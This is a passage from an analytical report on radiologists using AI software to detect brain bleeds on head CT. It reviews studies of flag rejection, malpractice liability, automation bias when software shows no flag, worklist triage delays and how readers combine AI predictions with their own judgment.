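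Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or may have begun to defer to the software without checking as carefully. The researchers compared the software's results with the radiologists' reports, not with an independent verdict, so the data can't show whether the extra acceptances were correct. The display also improved during the study, which could have made the flags easier to verify.

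A similar fall would not necessarily be an improvement for head CT. The Berlin software flagged about 322 scans, and 88 of the flags (27%) were false. If radiologists there had rejected only 12% of the flags, they would have reported bleeds on dozens of scans that had none. The right rejection rate equals the share of flags that are false, which differs between products and hospitals.

Radiologists also varied widely around the averages for pulmonary embolism. Some rejected half of the flags and others accepted nearly all of them, even after years of using the software. Years of experience in radiology did not clearly explain the difference.

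The study also recorded how often radiologists moved the pointer over an alert to display more detail. Those who did so for about 26% of alerts agreed with 91% of the flags. Agreement was 81% both among radiologists who rarely did it (8% of alerts) and among those who did it most (45%). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who rarely did it bypassed the software, while those who did it most examined its findings closely and rejected some. If that is right, two radiologists with the same rejection rate can need different help, because one isn't looking at the flags and the other may be rejecting them for good reasons.

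### The legal risk of rejecting a flag

A radiologist who rejects a correct flag may also have to defend that decision in court. In Del Gaizo's survey, 32% of respondents said they felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the software, and experiments with mock jurors suggest that this concern is justified.

Bernstein, Baird and colleagues published the first of these in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Some participants read a version without AI. In the other versions, the AI either found what the radiologist had missed or missed it too, and some also gave the AI's error rate.

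| Brain bleed case | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants knew its error rate | About 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist rejected it | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged it more harshly when the software had found the bleed. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a similar result for the chest case, a missed lung cancer. When the AI had detected the cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient.

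The error rate in the third row was the false omission rate, the share of the software's negative results that are wrong. When a radiologist rejects a flag, the share of positive results that are wrong matters instead. Bettelheim reports that participants were less likely to rule against the doctor when they had data on the system's errors. At a hospital like Berlin's, a defense lawyer could argue that three out of four discordant flags were false, and the patient's lawyer could reply that one in four is enough to justify looking very carefully.

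The radiologist's workflow also affected the verdict. In a follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The software correctly flagged a bleed on the CT, but the radiologist saw none. The patient received the clot-dissolving drug t-PA and suffered permanent brain damage.

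Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports how participants judged two versions of a case in which a radiologist wrongly disagreed with the software. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the software's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the software's result and reached the same wrong conclusion each time. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read twice.

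The patient in the story came to the same harm whether the radiologist read the scan once or twice, so the experiment shows how a hospital could make its radiologists easier to defend, but not whether a second reading would find more bleeds. Reading twice also takes more time. A quicker precaution, which neither experiment tested, might be to record why the radiologist rejected the flag, for example because an earlier scan showed the same calcification.

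Mock jurors may also decide differently from real ones because they read a short account of the case instead of hearing expert witnesses and debating the verdict. Every account ended in severe harm, and whenever the software and the radiologist disagreed, the software was right. In hospitals, radiologists correctly reject false flags far more often than they wrongly reject true ones, but correct rejections give nobody a reason to sue, so jurors see a very unrepresentative sample of disagreements.

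Radiologists may order extra tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. As Baird put it, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." If the Berlin radiologists had ordered a follow-up scan for every discordant flag, they would have scanned 29 patients whose bleeds the reports had missed and 88 patients who didn't need another scan. With product B in Stockholm, there would have been 94 unnecessary scans for three missed bleeds. Fear of a lawsuit could therefore reduce under-reliance on the software, but it could also lead to unnecessary scans, and their number would depend heavily on how many false flags the software raises.

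There are still few court decisions to guide hospitals. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association published a brief in November 2026 that divides responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and healthcare organizations. According to Bettelheim, the association also wants laws that protect clinicians when AI products harm patients, and that require AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform. Such protection might not cover a radiologist who rejects a correct flag, because the product worked and the harm came from overruling it. A court could still use the performance data to see how often similar flags are false.

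## Does the absence of a flag make a radiologist miss more?

Hemorrhage detection software doesn't flag most head CTs. The Berlin software left about 93% of scans unflagged, and the radiologists, working without its help, had reported a bleed in 33 of those scans. If they had known that the software had found nothing, they might have looked less carefully and missed some of the 33. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself.

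Experiments on mammograms and chest X-rays suggest that the absence of a flag does make radiologists miss more, sometimes much more. A limited search found no head CT experiment that compares how many unflagged bleeds radiologists miss with and without the software. The little evidence from hospitals makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

### What a missing flag tells the radiologist

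A missing flag means a bleed is much less likely. About 5.4% of the Berlin scans had a known bleed, compared with only 0.7% of the unflagged scans, or one in 140. A radiologist therefore has some reason to relax a little on unflagged scans. But when one of them does contain a bleed, the software has already missed it, and only the radiologist can still catch it.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, describe two ways a missing mark could cause a miss. Readers may search less thoroughly or stop sooner, or they may notice something suspicious but decide it is harmless because the software hasn't marked it. On a head CT, a radiologist unsure whether a faint line along the tentorium is blood or thickened dura might settle on dura because the software hasn't flagged it. Reading the scan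 before seeing the software's result would keep the result from affecting the search, but it could still sway the final decision.

Products also differ in what they show when they find nothing. In Singapore, an unflagged scan has no label, so a radiologist can't tell whether the software found no bleed, hasn't finished, or rejected the scan because the patient moved. The product in Poitiers instead displayed "no findings", and Qure.ai's program qER reports that it has analyzed the scan and found none of its target abnormalities. An explicit negative removes the ambiguity, but it probably reassures the radiologist more than a missing label does.

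### What is known from head CT?

In the head CT trial by Gaube and colleagues, the same participants read the same cases with and without AI advice, which is a suitable design for this question. But the main results combine over-reliance on the AI when it missed a bleed with over-reliance when it raised a false alarm.

A British study, *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)* (Novak, Shah and colleagues, 2026), gives a hint. Thirty clinicians read 150 head CTs, first without qER and then with it. qER detected only 57.6% of the bleeds in the brain tissue and 65.0% of those in the ventricles. According to the results manuscript in the trial registry, the readers' sensitivity for these two types did not improve with qER, although it rose for bleeds overall.

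Readers could miss more of the bleeds the program overlooks even if their average sensitivity stays the same. Suppose they detect 85% of bleeds in the brain tissue on their own, and the program raises this to 92% for the bleeds it finds. For the average to stay at 85%, their sensitivity for the other bleeds would have to fall to about 75%. But the average would also stay the same if the program made no difference to either group of bleeds. The program can also flag a scan for one bleed and overlook another, so a scan with a missed bleed type may still have been flagged.

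Two studies of routine reports are more reassuring. In Poitiers, the software missed nine bleeds on scans from the day and evening, when radiologists could see its "no findings" message, and the final reports included all nine. In Moscow, where radiologists could choose to view the software's results, they reported all 45 bleeds it missed. These results would be very unlikely if the absence of a flag made radiologists miss half the bleeds they would otherwise catch. But with only nine bleeds in Poitiers, the true miss rate there could plausibly be as high as about a third, and some of the Moscow radiologists may never have opened the software's results. Neither study had other radiologists read the same scans without the software for comparison.

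### What radiologists say about themselves

In Del Gaizo's teleradiology survey, four of 65 radiologists (6.2%, 95% CI 2.4% to 14.8%) agreed that they tend to scrutinize a scan less thoroughly if the AI labels it negative. None of the 23 neuroradiologists agreed, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The true share could be higher. Radiologists might be reluctant to admit, even anonymously, that they look less carefully, and some may not notice that they do. Del Gaizo and colleagues warn that the answers are not evidence of behavior. The 43% of respondents who agreed that the software rarely misses clinically important bleeds had a reason to feel reassured when it raised no flag.

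Readers may not notice when software misses a larger share of cancers than it did before. The mammogram readers in the study by Alberdi and colleagues had used the same software in an earlier trial, where it missed about a third of the cancers. In the new set it missed two-thirds. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards, and four of them thought the share of missed cancers had not changed. Five found the marks more useful than before because fewer marks seemed distracting.

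The survey also covered effort, not results. A radiologist may find every bleed on an unflagged scan despite spending less time on it, or notice but dismiss a faint one despite searching as carefully as ever.

### Mammograms that the computer left unmarked

Alberdi and colleagues chose 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of which showed a cancer. Of those 30, the software had marked the cancer correctly in 10, marked only the wrong places in 11, and marked nothing in 9. Twenty readers saw all 60 sets with the software's marks. They recommended recalling the patient in only 21% of their readings of the 9 cancer cases with no marks.

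The result was so low that the team ran a second study to check whether the cancers were too hard to see. Nineteen other readers with similar experience read the same cases without the software and recalled the unmarked cancers 46% of the time.

| Type of case | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
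| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Six experienced readers later reviewed the cancers, and the team concluded that six of the 30 were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six cancers, readers recalled unmarked cancers 33% of the time with the software and 54% without it. But this comparison includes only five unmarked cancers.

A bigger problem is that the team could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because it planned the second study only after seeing the first result. Readers with the software also did nine percentage points worse on cancers it had marked correctly. That difference could be due to chance, or it may mean that this group was less inclined to recall patients in general. If so, the missing marks would account for roughly 16 points of the 25-point difference on unmarked cancers.

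The last row of the table shows that readers with the software were more often right about normal mammograms that had no marks. This fits the idea that the absence of a mark makes readers more willing to call a case normal, whether or not it is. In a hospital, nearly all unflagged scans are normal, so the reassurance would usually be harmless or even save the patient a needless test.

### Chest X-rays with a false "Normal"

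Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, avoided comparing different groups by having the same radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. Half showed a lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists believed they were testing real AI programs, but the researchers had chosen every result and labeled four of the cancers "Normal".

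Without AI, the radiologists missed 2.7% of these four cancers. They missed 33.0% when they believed the hospital would keep the AI's result in the patient's file, and 26.7% when they believed the result would be deleted. The difference between 33.0% and 26.7% could be due to chance.

In a third version, the program also drew a box around the suspicious area whenever it called an X-ray abnormal. The four cancers the program missed had no box, but radiologists missed fewer of them, 20.7%. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on other X-rays, leaving them more attention for those without boxes. But this version always came last, so the radiologists may also have improved because they had already seen the same X-rays three times.

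The experiment was small. The team excluded one of the six radiologists, who had not fully believed the cover story, and each percentage comes from 20 readings. The label was also much harder to overlook than a missing flag, because "Normal" appeared in the corner of the image and the experimenter read it aloud. The results therefore apply best to products that state a negative result.

### Following the readers' eyes

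*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial program and tracked readers' eyes. Ten readers from the British breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The program had missed 14 of the cancers. The readers' median sensitivity for these 14 fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

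The readers also made slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze) on these cancers, 0.44 per second with AI and 0.47 without. Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, attributes the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". But fixations per second fell by only 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and then dismissed it, which is the second mechanism that Alberdi and colleagues describe.

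The AI session always came second, so something other than the AI may have changed between the two. Readers' specificity for normal cases that the program had falsely marked also rose, from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* includes one such case. The program displayed three marks on that mammogram, yet the number of readers who marked a false spot fell from six of ten without AI to two with it. If readers were more reluctant to recall anyone in the second session, their sensitivity for the missed cancers would fall too.

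In another eye-tracking study, radiologists reading mammograms with AI spent more time on the areas it had marked and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* (2025). Even on a flagged head CT, a false mark on a calcified vessel might therefore draw attention away from a real bleed elsewhere.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Detection of Cerebral Aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2024) found that nine radiologists read scans faster with AI software, averaging 136 seconds instead of 179. Many trusted that its makers had designed it to find nearly everything and worried little about aneurysms it might miss. Some said that it encourages complacency. The experiment tested only false marks, so it can't measure the effect of missing ones.

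### How far do these results carry over to brain bleeds?

The table compares the cases that the software missed. The last column takes the cancers that readers caught without the software and shows what share of them they missed with it.

| Study | What readers saw on these cases | Caught without software | Caught with software | Share of catches lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues, all nine unmarked cancers | No marks | 46% | 21% | 54% |
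| Alberdi and colleagues, five probably visible ones | No marks | 54% | 33% | 39% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | "Normal" | 97% | 67% to 79% | 19% to 31% |
| Taib and colleagues | No mark on the cancer | 71% | 39% | 45% |

Three experiments suggest that the absence of a flag makes radiologists miss more. They had different designs and different weaknesses, so the effect is hard to dismiss altogether. Its size on head CT is much less certain.

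The effect may be smaller in hospitals than in these experiments. A radiologist reading a real scan is responsible for a patient, whereas missing a cancer in the experiments harmed no one. Radiologists may also trust head CT software less, as the teleradiologists in Del Gaizo's survey did. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists generally give AI predictions too little weight. If that is also true of negative results, a missing flag would have less influence.

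Other differences suggest a larger effect. In the study by Taib and colleagues, the program missed 14 of 40 cancers, often enough for an attentive radiologist to become suspicious. In Stockholm, only one scan in 230 had a bleed that Aidoc's software didn't flag. A radiologist there could work for weeks without seeing the software miss a bleed, and would have little reason to doubt it when it did.

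In an editorial that Hall quotes, the breast radiologist Paola Clauser warns that radiologists who are used to an AI program performing well might not notice if it gets worse after a software update. The readers that Alberdi and colleagues studied were in a similar position. In the earlier trial, each set of 60 cases had included only one or two unmarked cancers, so a mammogram without marks was usually normal, and nobody told the readers that the new set was different.

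### Why routine data rarely settle the question

A hospital could compare radiologists who see the software's results with radiologists who don't, and count how many unflagged bleeds each group misses. This is difficult because good software leaves few bleeds unflagged.

In Stockholm, the first readers missed seven of the 17 bleeds that Aidoc didn't flag, or 41%, without seeing its results. Suppose that seeing no flag raised this to 55%. The standard formula gives the number of unflagged bleeds that a study would need in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase:

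(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.41 × 0.59 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ (0.55 − 0.41)² = 196

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of success. With one unflagged bleed per 230 scans, the number of scans in each group is:

196 × 230 = about 45,000

Both groups together would need 90,000 scans. To detect a rise half as large, to 48%, each group would need about 180,000 scans. By comparison, Savage and colleagues' evaluation of Aidoc's software in Alabama covered nearly 10,000 scans, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. At Stockholm's rate, these would include 43 unflagged bleeds, split between the periods with and without the software.

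The number of scans needed to measure the effect depends heavily on the software and the hospital. In Geneva, the software missed one bleed per 41 scans, and the residents, who couldn't see its results, missed 11% of those bleeds. Detecting a rise in their miss rate to 25% would take about 115 unflagged bleeds, or 4,700 scans, in each group. A hospital with less sensitive software and more bleeds could therefore measure the effect with far fewer scans.

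Besides needing many scans, the study would have to run the software on the control group's scans and hide the results from the radiologists, so that researchers could identify the bleeds the software would not have flagged. Someone would also have to reread every unflagged scan in both groups to find the bleeds that both the software and the radiologist missed.

### How large an effect would cancel the benefit?

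The studies in which radiologists read without the software show how many more bleeds they could catch with correct flags, and how many they catch on their own but could miss if the software failed to flag them.

| Readers, all compared with Aidoc | Could gain: bleeds only the software caught | Could lose: bleeds only the readers caught | Share of these the readers would have to lose to cancel the gain |
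|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm first readers | 17 | 10 | More than 100% |
| Berlin reports | 29 | 33 | 88% |
| Stockholm second readers | 6 | 15 | 40% |
| Geneva residents | 6 | 47 | 13% |

In the mammogram and X-ray experiments, readers missed 19% to 54% of the findings they would otherwise have caught. A loss of that size would still leave a net gain for the Stockholm first readers and in Berlin, but a net loss for the Geneva residents. The Stockholm second readers could end up with either.

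These thresholds assume that radiologists accept every correct flag. If they reject some, the gain shrinks and a smaller loss would cancel it. The residents in Geneva caught most bleeds without help, so the software's flags could add few detections, but relying on the software when it flagged nothing could make them miss many bleeds they would otherwise have caught. Software that misses more bleeds than the radiologist does is therefore riskier to rely on, even if it sometimes finds one the radiologist missed.

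### Do unflagged bleeds wait longer?

A missing flag can also harm a patient even if the radiologist reads the scan just as carefully. If flagged scans move to the front of the queue, a scan with a bleed the AI missed may wait longer to be read.

O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?*, measured how long scans waited to be read in a busy academic neuroradiology practice between 2017 and 2019. The practice first showed flags in a pop-up window on a side monitor, then marked flagged scans in the reading list. Neither change affected the wait. In the third phase, radiologists used the flags to reorder the list. According to the summary on Aidoc's website, flagged scans then waited 12.02 minutes and unflagged scans 15.45, after adjusting for how busy the queue was.

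The gap of 3.43 minutes is not the delay that the software caused. Part of it comes from flagged scans moving forward, and only the rest from unflagged scans moving back. If both kinds would otherwise have waited equally long, and reordering doesn't change the average wait across all scans, then the delay for an unflagged scan is the gap multiplied by the share of scans with a flag. At Berlin's 6.5%, it would be:

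3.43 × 0.065 = 0.22 minutes

The average delay for an unflagged scan is about 13 seconds, and it would be about half a minute if 15% of scans had a flag. An unflagged scan could wait longer if several flagged ones arrived together, but in a queue this short, the delay is unlikely to matter much.

Routine scans can wait far longer to be read. At Geisinger in 2017, Arbabshirani and colleagues used their software to upgrade 94 of 347 routine scans to urgent. Radiologists read the upgraded scans after a median of 19 minutes and the rest after 512 minutes, about eight and a half hours. The software's sensitivity was 70%, which implies that about 26 scans with a bleed stayed routine. Those scans would probably have waited about as long without the software, so these patients mostly missed out on a faster read. But a doctor who assumes the software will pick out every urgent case might be less likely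 to phone the radiologist about one.

The effect on emergency scans seems smaller because radiologists already read them quickly. In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, radiologists opened flagged inpatient and outpatient scans significantly sooner, but not flagged emergency scans. Flags don't always speed up reports. Enesco writes in *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* that in the Alabama evaluation, reports on scans with a bleed took an average of 147.1 minutes without the software and 149.9 with it. Flagging shouldn't delay unflagged scans if it doesn't speed up the flagged ones.

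Reordering scans might also affect how radiologists read them. Once radiologists have read the flagged scans, very few of those left show a bleed, and people tend to find fewer targets when they expect few. Alberdi and colleagues cite a study of lung disease in which radiologists' judgments depended on how common the disease was among the cases they read. In AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can prescreen head CT studies for urgent findings*, developers of a head CT triage program warned that automation bias could cause radiologists to overlook bleeds on scans the program had marked negative. None of the waiting-time studies measured whether this happened.

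### Software that drafts the whole report

Newer software may make the problem harder to avoid because it drafts a report for the radiologist to correct and sign instead of sending a flag. If the software misses a bleed, the draft may state that there is no intracranial hemorrhage. The radiologist then has to notice the bleed and delete the statement that contradicts it. Such a statement is closer to the "Normal" label in the chest X-ray experiment than to a missing flag.

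Aidoc is testing such a product, called First Read. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports the company's own preliminary results, released on November 30, 2026. Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases without knowing which reports had started as AI drafts. According to Aidoc, they found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

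If these results hold up, the drafts helped radiologists overall. But the CT figure combines many kinds of findings, and few of the drafts would have left out a bleed. Radiologists could make fewer errors on average and still miss more of the bleeds that a draft leaves out.

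## Does reading with the software deliver the gain that pooling promises?

Experienced radiologists mostly don't get the gain that pooling promises when they read with the software. When radiologists at an Alabama hospital began using it, they detected about the same share of bleeds as before and reported slightly more bleeds that weren't there. Residents and emergency doctors gained much more in reading tests, largely because they missed more bleeds to begin with.

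### The most that pooling could achieve

The ideal rule counts a bleed as found if either the radiologist or the software finds it, and assumes that the radiologist rejects every false flag. Sensitivity under this rule is:

1 − (joint misses ÷ all bleeds)

In the made-up hospital, where two of 100 bleeds are missed by both the radiologist and the software, sensitivity would reach 98% and specificity would stay at the radiologist's level. In Stockholm, the rule would have raised the first readers' sensitivity from 86% to 96%.

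Real reading will usually fall short of the gain that pooling promises. To achieve it, the radiologist would have to accept every correct flag, reject every false one, and still catch every unflagged bleed they would have caught alone. The first two requirements conflict when a flagged finding is ambiguous. A radiologist who can't tell a 2 mm film of blood from thickened dura will tend to accept flags on both or reject flags on both.

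A radiologist using the software could occasionally do better than the pooling rule. A false flag might lead the radiologist to look again and find a real bleed elsewhere that both had missed. The radiologist might also withdraw a false alarm after seeing the software's result, whereas the rule would keep it. Still, the pooled figure is best read as an upper bound on how many more bleeds a hospital will find.

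### Few misses left to recover

Savage and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, compared two periods at the Alabama hospital in 2021. The Aidoc software ran in both, but radiologists saw its pop-up alerts only in the second. The readers were neuroradiologists and emergency radiologists, 24 in the first period and 25 in the second, according to AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?*

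| | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 3,716 | 6,238 |
| Scans with a bleed | 735 | 1,368 |
| Sensitivity | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Bleeds missed (calculated) | About 10 | About 15 |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Bleeds wrongly reported (calculated) | About 6 | About 34 |

With a sensitivity of 98.6%, the radiologists missed about ten bleeds in 3,716 scans, or fewer than three per 1,000 scans. Software could have caught at most those ten. If it had caught 71% of them, as Aidoc did with the bleeds that first readers in Stockholm missed, it would have found about seven.

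In the second period, the radiologists missed about four fewer bleeds than they would have at the earlier rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also reported about 24 more false bleeds than they would have at the earlier rate, and the fall in specificity was statistically significant. The share of reported bleeds that were real fell from 99.0% to 97.5%. AuntMinnie gives the second figure as 99.7%, but an improvement would be inconsistent with the fall in specificity.

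The study was too small to detect even a large relative benefit. Suppose the software halved the miss rate, from 1.4% to 0.7%. For an 80% chance of detecting this, the number of bleeds in each period would have to be:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.014 × 0.986 + 0.007 × 0.993) ÷ 0.007² = about 3,300

That is more than four times as many as in the first period. The comparison also wasn't randomized. The periods were months apart, and bleeds were slightly more common in the second, so something other than the alerts may have affected the specificity. Still, one would expect more false reports if radiologists accepted some of the false flags.

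Radiologists in Seoul had even less room to improve. *Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists’ workflow* (2025) compared 541 scans from the 35 days before they began using a Korean program with 415 from the 35 days after. Two general radiologists with ten years' experience read all the scans and didn't know a study was under way. Two neuroradiologists then reviewed every scan without seeing the earlier readings. The radiologists' average daily sensitivity was about 100% in both periods.

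The program missed two bleeds and falsely flagged four scans, and the radiologists read all six correctly. The program did change the order of their work. It put a probability score beside each scan in the worklist, and the median position of a scan with a bleed moved from about seventh in the day's reading order to between first and second.

### Larger gains in reading tests

The AI-REACT study by Novak and colleagues tested 10 general radiologists, 15 emergency clinicians and 5 radiographers, the staff who operate the scanners. Their average sensitivity for bleeds rose from 84.6% without the qER program to 91.6% with it. The radiologists improved only from 93.9% to 95.4%. Since everyone read the same scans, these averages imply that the other 20 readers improved from about 80% to about 90%.

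The readers also raised more false alarms. Their specificity for critical abnormalities, a group that includes bleeds, stroke damage and skull fractures, fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. Flags for bleeds may not be the main cause, because the program marked stroke damage on 30% of the scans that had none.

Novak and colleagues think the program mainly made readers more likely to call a scan abnormal, whether or not it was. The readers' ability to separate abnormal scans from normal ones did not improve significantly for critical abnormalities as a whole, but it did for bleeds. The area under the curve for bleeds rose from 0.853 to 0.956, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The program's maker, Qure.ai, supported the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

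Residents gained even more in an Italian study. In *AI assistance improves radiology resident reader performance in CT diagnosis*, D'Angelo, Ascenti and colleagues (2026) had two residents together read 1,337 scans, half of which showed a bleed. The residents read the scans first without the software, then with it at least 30 days later. Their misses fell from 101 to 41, and their sensitivity rose from 85% to 94%. Missed subdural bleeds fell from 32 to 9, and missed small bleeds from 48 to 21.

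The residents' false positives also fell, from 87 to 21. If they had only become more willing to report a bleed, false positives would have risen, so they must have become better at telling bleeds from harmless findings. The software may have helped them dismiss doubtful spots, but part of the improvement could have come from seeing the same scans twice.

Less specialized readers don't always benefit from the software. In *Development and evaluation of a deep learning-assisted diagnostic support system*, five Japanese radiologic technologists read 100 scans, half of them with a bleed. The researchers compared their performance with and without AI for any bleed and for each of five types. Performance improved significantly with AI in only 5 of the 30 comparisons.

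### Twelve flagged bleeds that Moscow's reports left out

The Moscow radiologists missed 12 bleeds that the software had flagged, even though they could see its results, so these misses directly measure how far they fell short of the ideal rule. The radiologists and the software never missed the same bleed in this sample, so the rule would have given a sensitivity of 100%, compared with the radiologists' 98.9%.

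One of the 12 was a small epidural bleed in a 45-year-old man who had fallen while drunk and broken his forearm. Another was a small subdural bleed in an 86-year-old woman who had fainted. But three of the patients had recently had surgery or a drain, after which some blood is normal, and two had old subdural bleeds, so fewer than 12 of the bleeds were fresh and unexpected.

Khoruzhaya and colleagues write that the radiologists did not use the software's results "for unknown reasons". The radiologists may never have opened the results, or may have looked at them and disagreed. For one small subdural bleed, the software marked only part of the blood and named the wrong type of bleed, which would have made its correct flag less convincing.

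The software also raised 293 false flags, while the radiologists wrongly reported only four bleeds. They therefore rejected or never saw at least 289 of the false flags, and came very close to the ideal rule on that side. Accepting every flag would have caught the 12 missed bleeds, but it could have raised the number of wrongly reported bleeds from 4 to 297 and cut specificity from 99.8% to about 87%. (The paper's table gives 83.9%, based on 368 false flags instead of the 293 reported elsewhere in it.)

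This burden varied by product. One program wrongly flagged 25% of its bleed-free scans and the other two flagged 8% to 9%, though all three had fairly similar sensitivities, between 93% and 97%.

Even the ideal figure for Moscow is uncertain. Khoruzhaya and colleagues calculate that a sample like theirs could have contained up to three bleeds that both the radiologists and the software missed, which would lower the figure to 99.7%. Carey reports in *Study reinforces radiologist role in ICH diagnosis* (2025) that their conference abstract gives 99.5% and mentions "overlapping errors". In a sample of 1,101 bleeds, 99.5% would mean five or six joint misses. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many bleeds the software's flags had already helped radiologists find.

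### Why do the results differ?

| Readers | Scans with an abnormality | Sensitivity without software | Sensitivity with software | Share of misses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two general radiologists, Seoul | 12% to 13% | About 100% | About 100% | Almost none to remove |
| Neuroradiologists and emergency radiologists, Alabama | 20% to 22% | 98.6% | 98.9% | 21% (not significant) |
| General radiologists, AI-REACT | 65% | 93.9% | 95.4% | 25% |
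| Emergency clinicians and radiographers, AI-REACT | 65% | About 80% | About 90% | About half |
| Two residents together, Italy | 50% | 85% | 94% | 59% |

(The AI-REACT share covers all critical abnormalities. The others cover only bleeds.)

Readers who started with lower sensitivity gained more, partly because they had missed more bleeds to begin with. The software also helped them catch a larger share of the bleeds they had missed. A likely reason is that less experienced readers overlook some fairly obvious bleeds, which software usually flags. The few bleeds that a neuroradiologist misses tend to be difficult for the software too.

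The balance between extra detections and false alarms also depends on the share of scans that are abnormal. In AI-REACT, readers' sensitivity for critical abnormalities rose by about 7 percentage points with the program, and their specificity fell by about 5.5 points. In 1,000 scans with the study's mix of normal and abnormal scans, that would mean 45 more abnormal scans detected and 19 more false alarms. If only 10% of the scans were abnormal, the same changes would mean 7 more abnormal scans detected and 50 more false alarms.

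Radiologists in tests also lack some of the information they would have in a hospital. Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Yun and colleagues in which software raised the accuracy of certified radiologists by 2.8% and of other physicians by 3.2%. According to the Seoul paper, readers in that trial lacked the patient's clinical history, which the Seoul radiologists had. Software may be more useful when the reader has less information.

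Hospital conditions could also make the software more useful than a test suggests. Novak and colleagues note that their readers did not face the fatigue and distractions of normal work. The Alabama radiologists worked under those conditions and still missed very few bleeds, but a hospital with a heavier workload or less specialized readers could gain more.

### Two mistakes in combining the answers

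Radiologists may also be bad at combining the software's answer with their own. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 227 radiologists, chest X-rays from 324 patients, and a program that gave a probability for each condition. Five chest specialists set the reference standard. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance.

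When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to those predictions. This made them more accurate when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain, so the two effects roughly canceled out.

To find out what went wrong, the team modeled how the radiologists updated their estimates. It used odds, the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

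log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more often the AI gives that prediction when the condition is present than when it is absent. Someone combining two independent sources correctly would give both terms a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition has a 20% chance of being present, and the AI's evidence has a strength of 10. The correct probability would be 71%, but with the weights in the formula, the radiologist ends up at 35%.

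The second mistake, treating the AI as an independent source, matters because the AI's score and the radiologist's judgment are based on the same image. A radiologist may already have noticed a hazy patch that would normally get a high AI score. A middling score should then make the radiologist less suspicious, though taken alone it may seem like a reason to be more suspicious. In 22.5% of the readings, ignoring the overlap meant adjusting the estimate in the wrong direction, and on those readings AI assistance made the estimates worse.

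The same mistake could make a radiologist too reassured when the software doesn't flag a head CT. Suppose the radiologist thinks a faint line has a 50% chance of being blood, and the software leaves 95% of harmless lines unflagged. If it flags 90% of bleeds, the lack of a flag lowers the chance to about 10%. If it flags only 71% of the bleeds that are hard for people to see, the chance falls only to about 23%.

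Later work supports parts of this account. In a separate experiment reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people also gave AI advice too little weight. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalyzed the data on the 227 radiologists and found that, among those with similar accuracy, the ones whose confidence better matched their accuracy improved more with AI. Telling all radiologists to trust the software more would therefore suit some better than others.

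### Could a hospital give each scan to one or the other?

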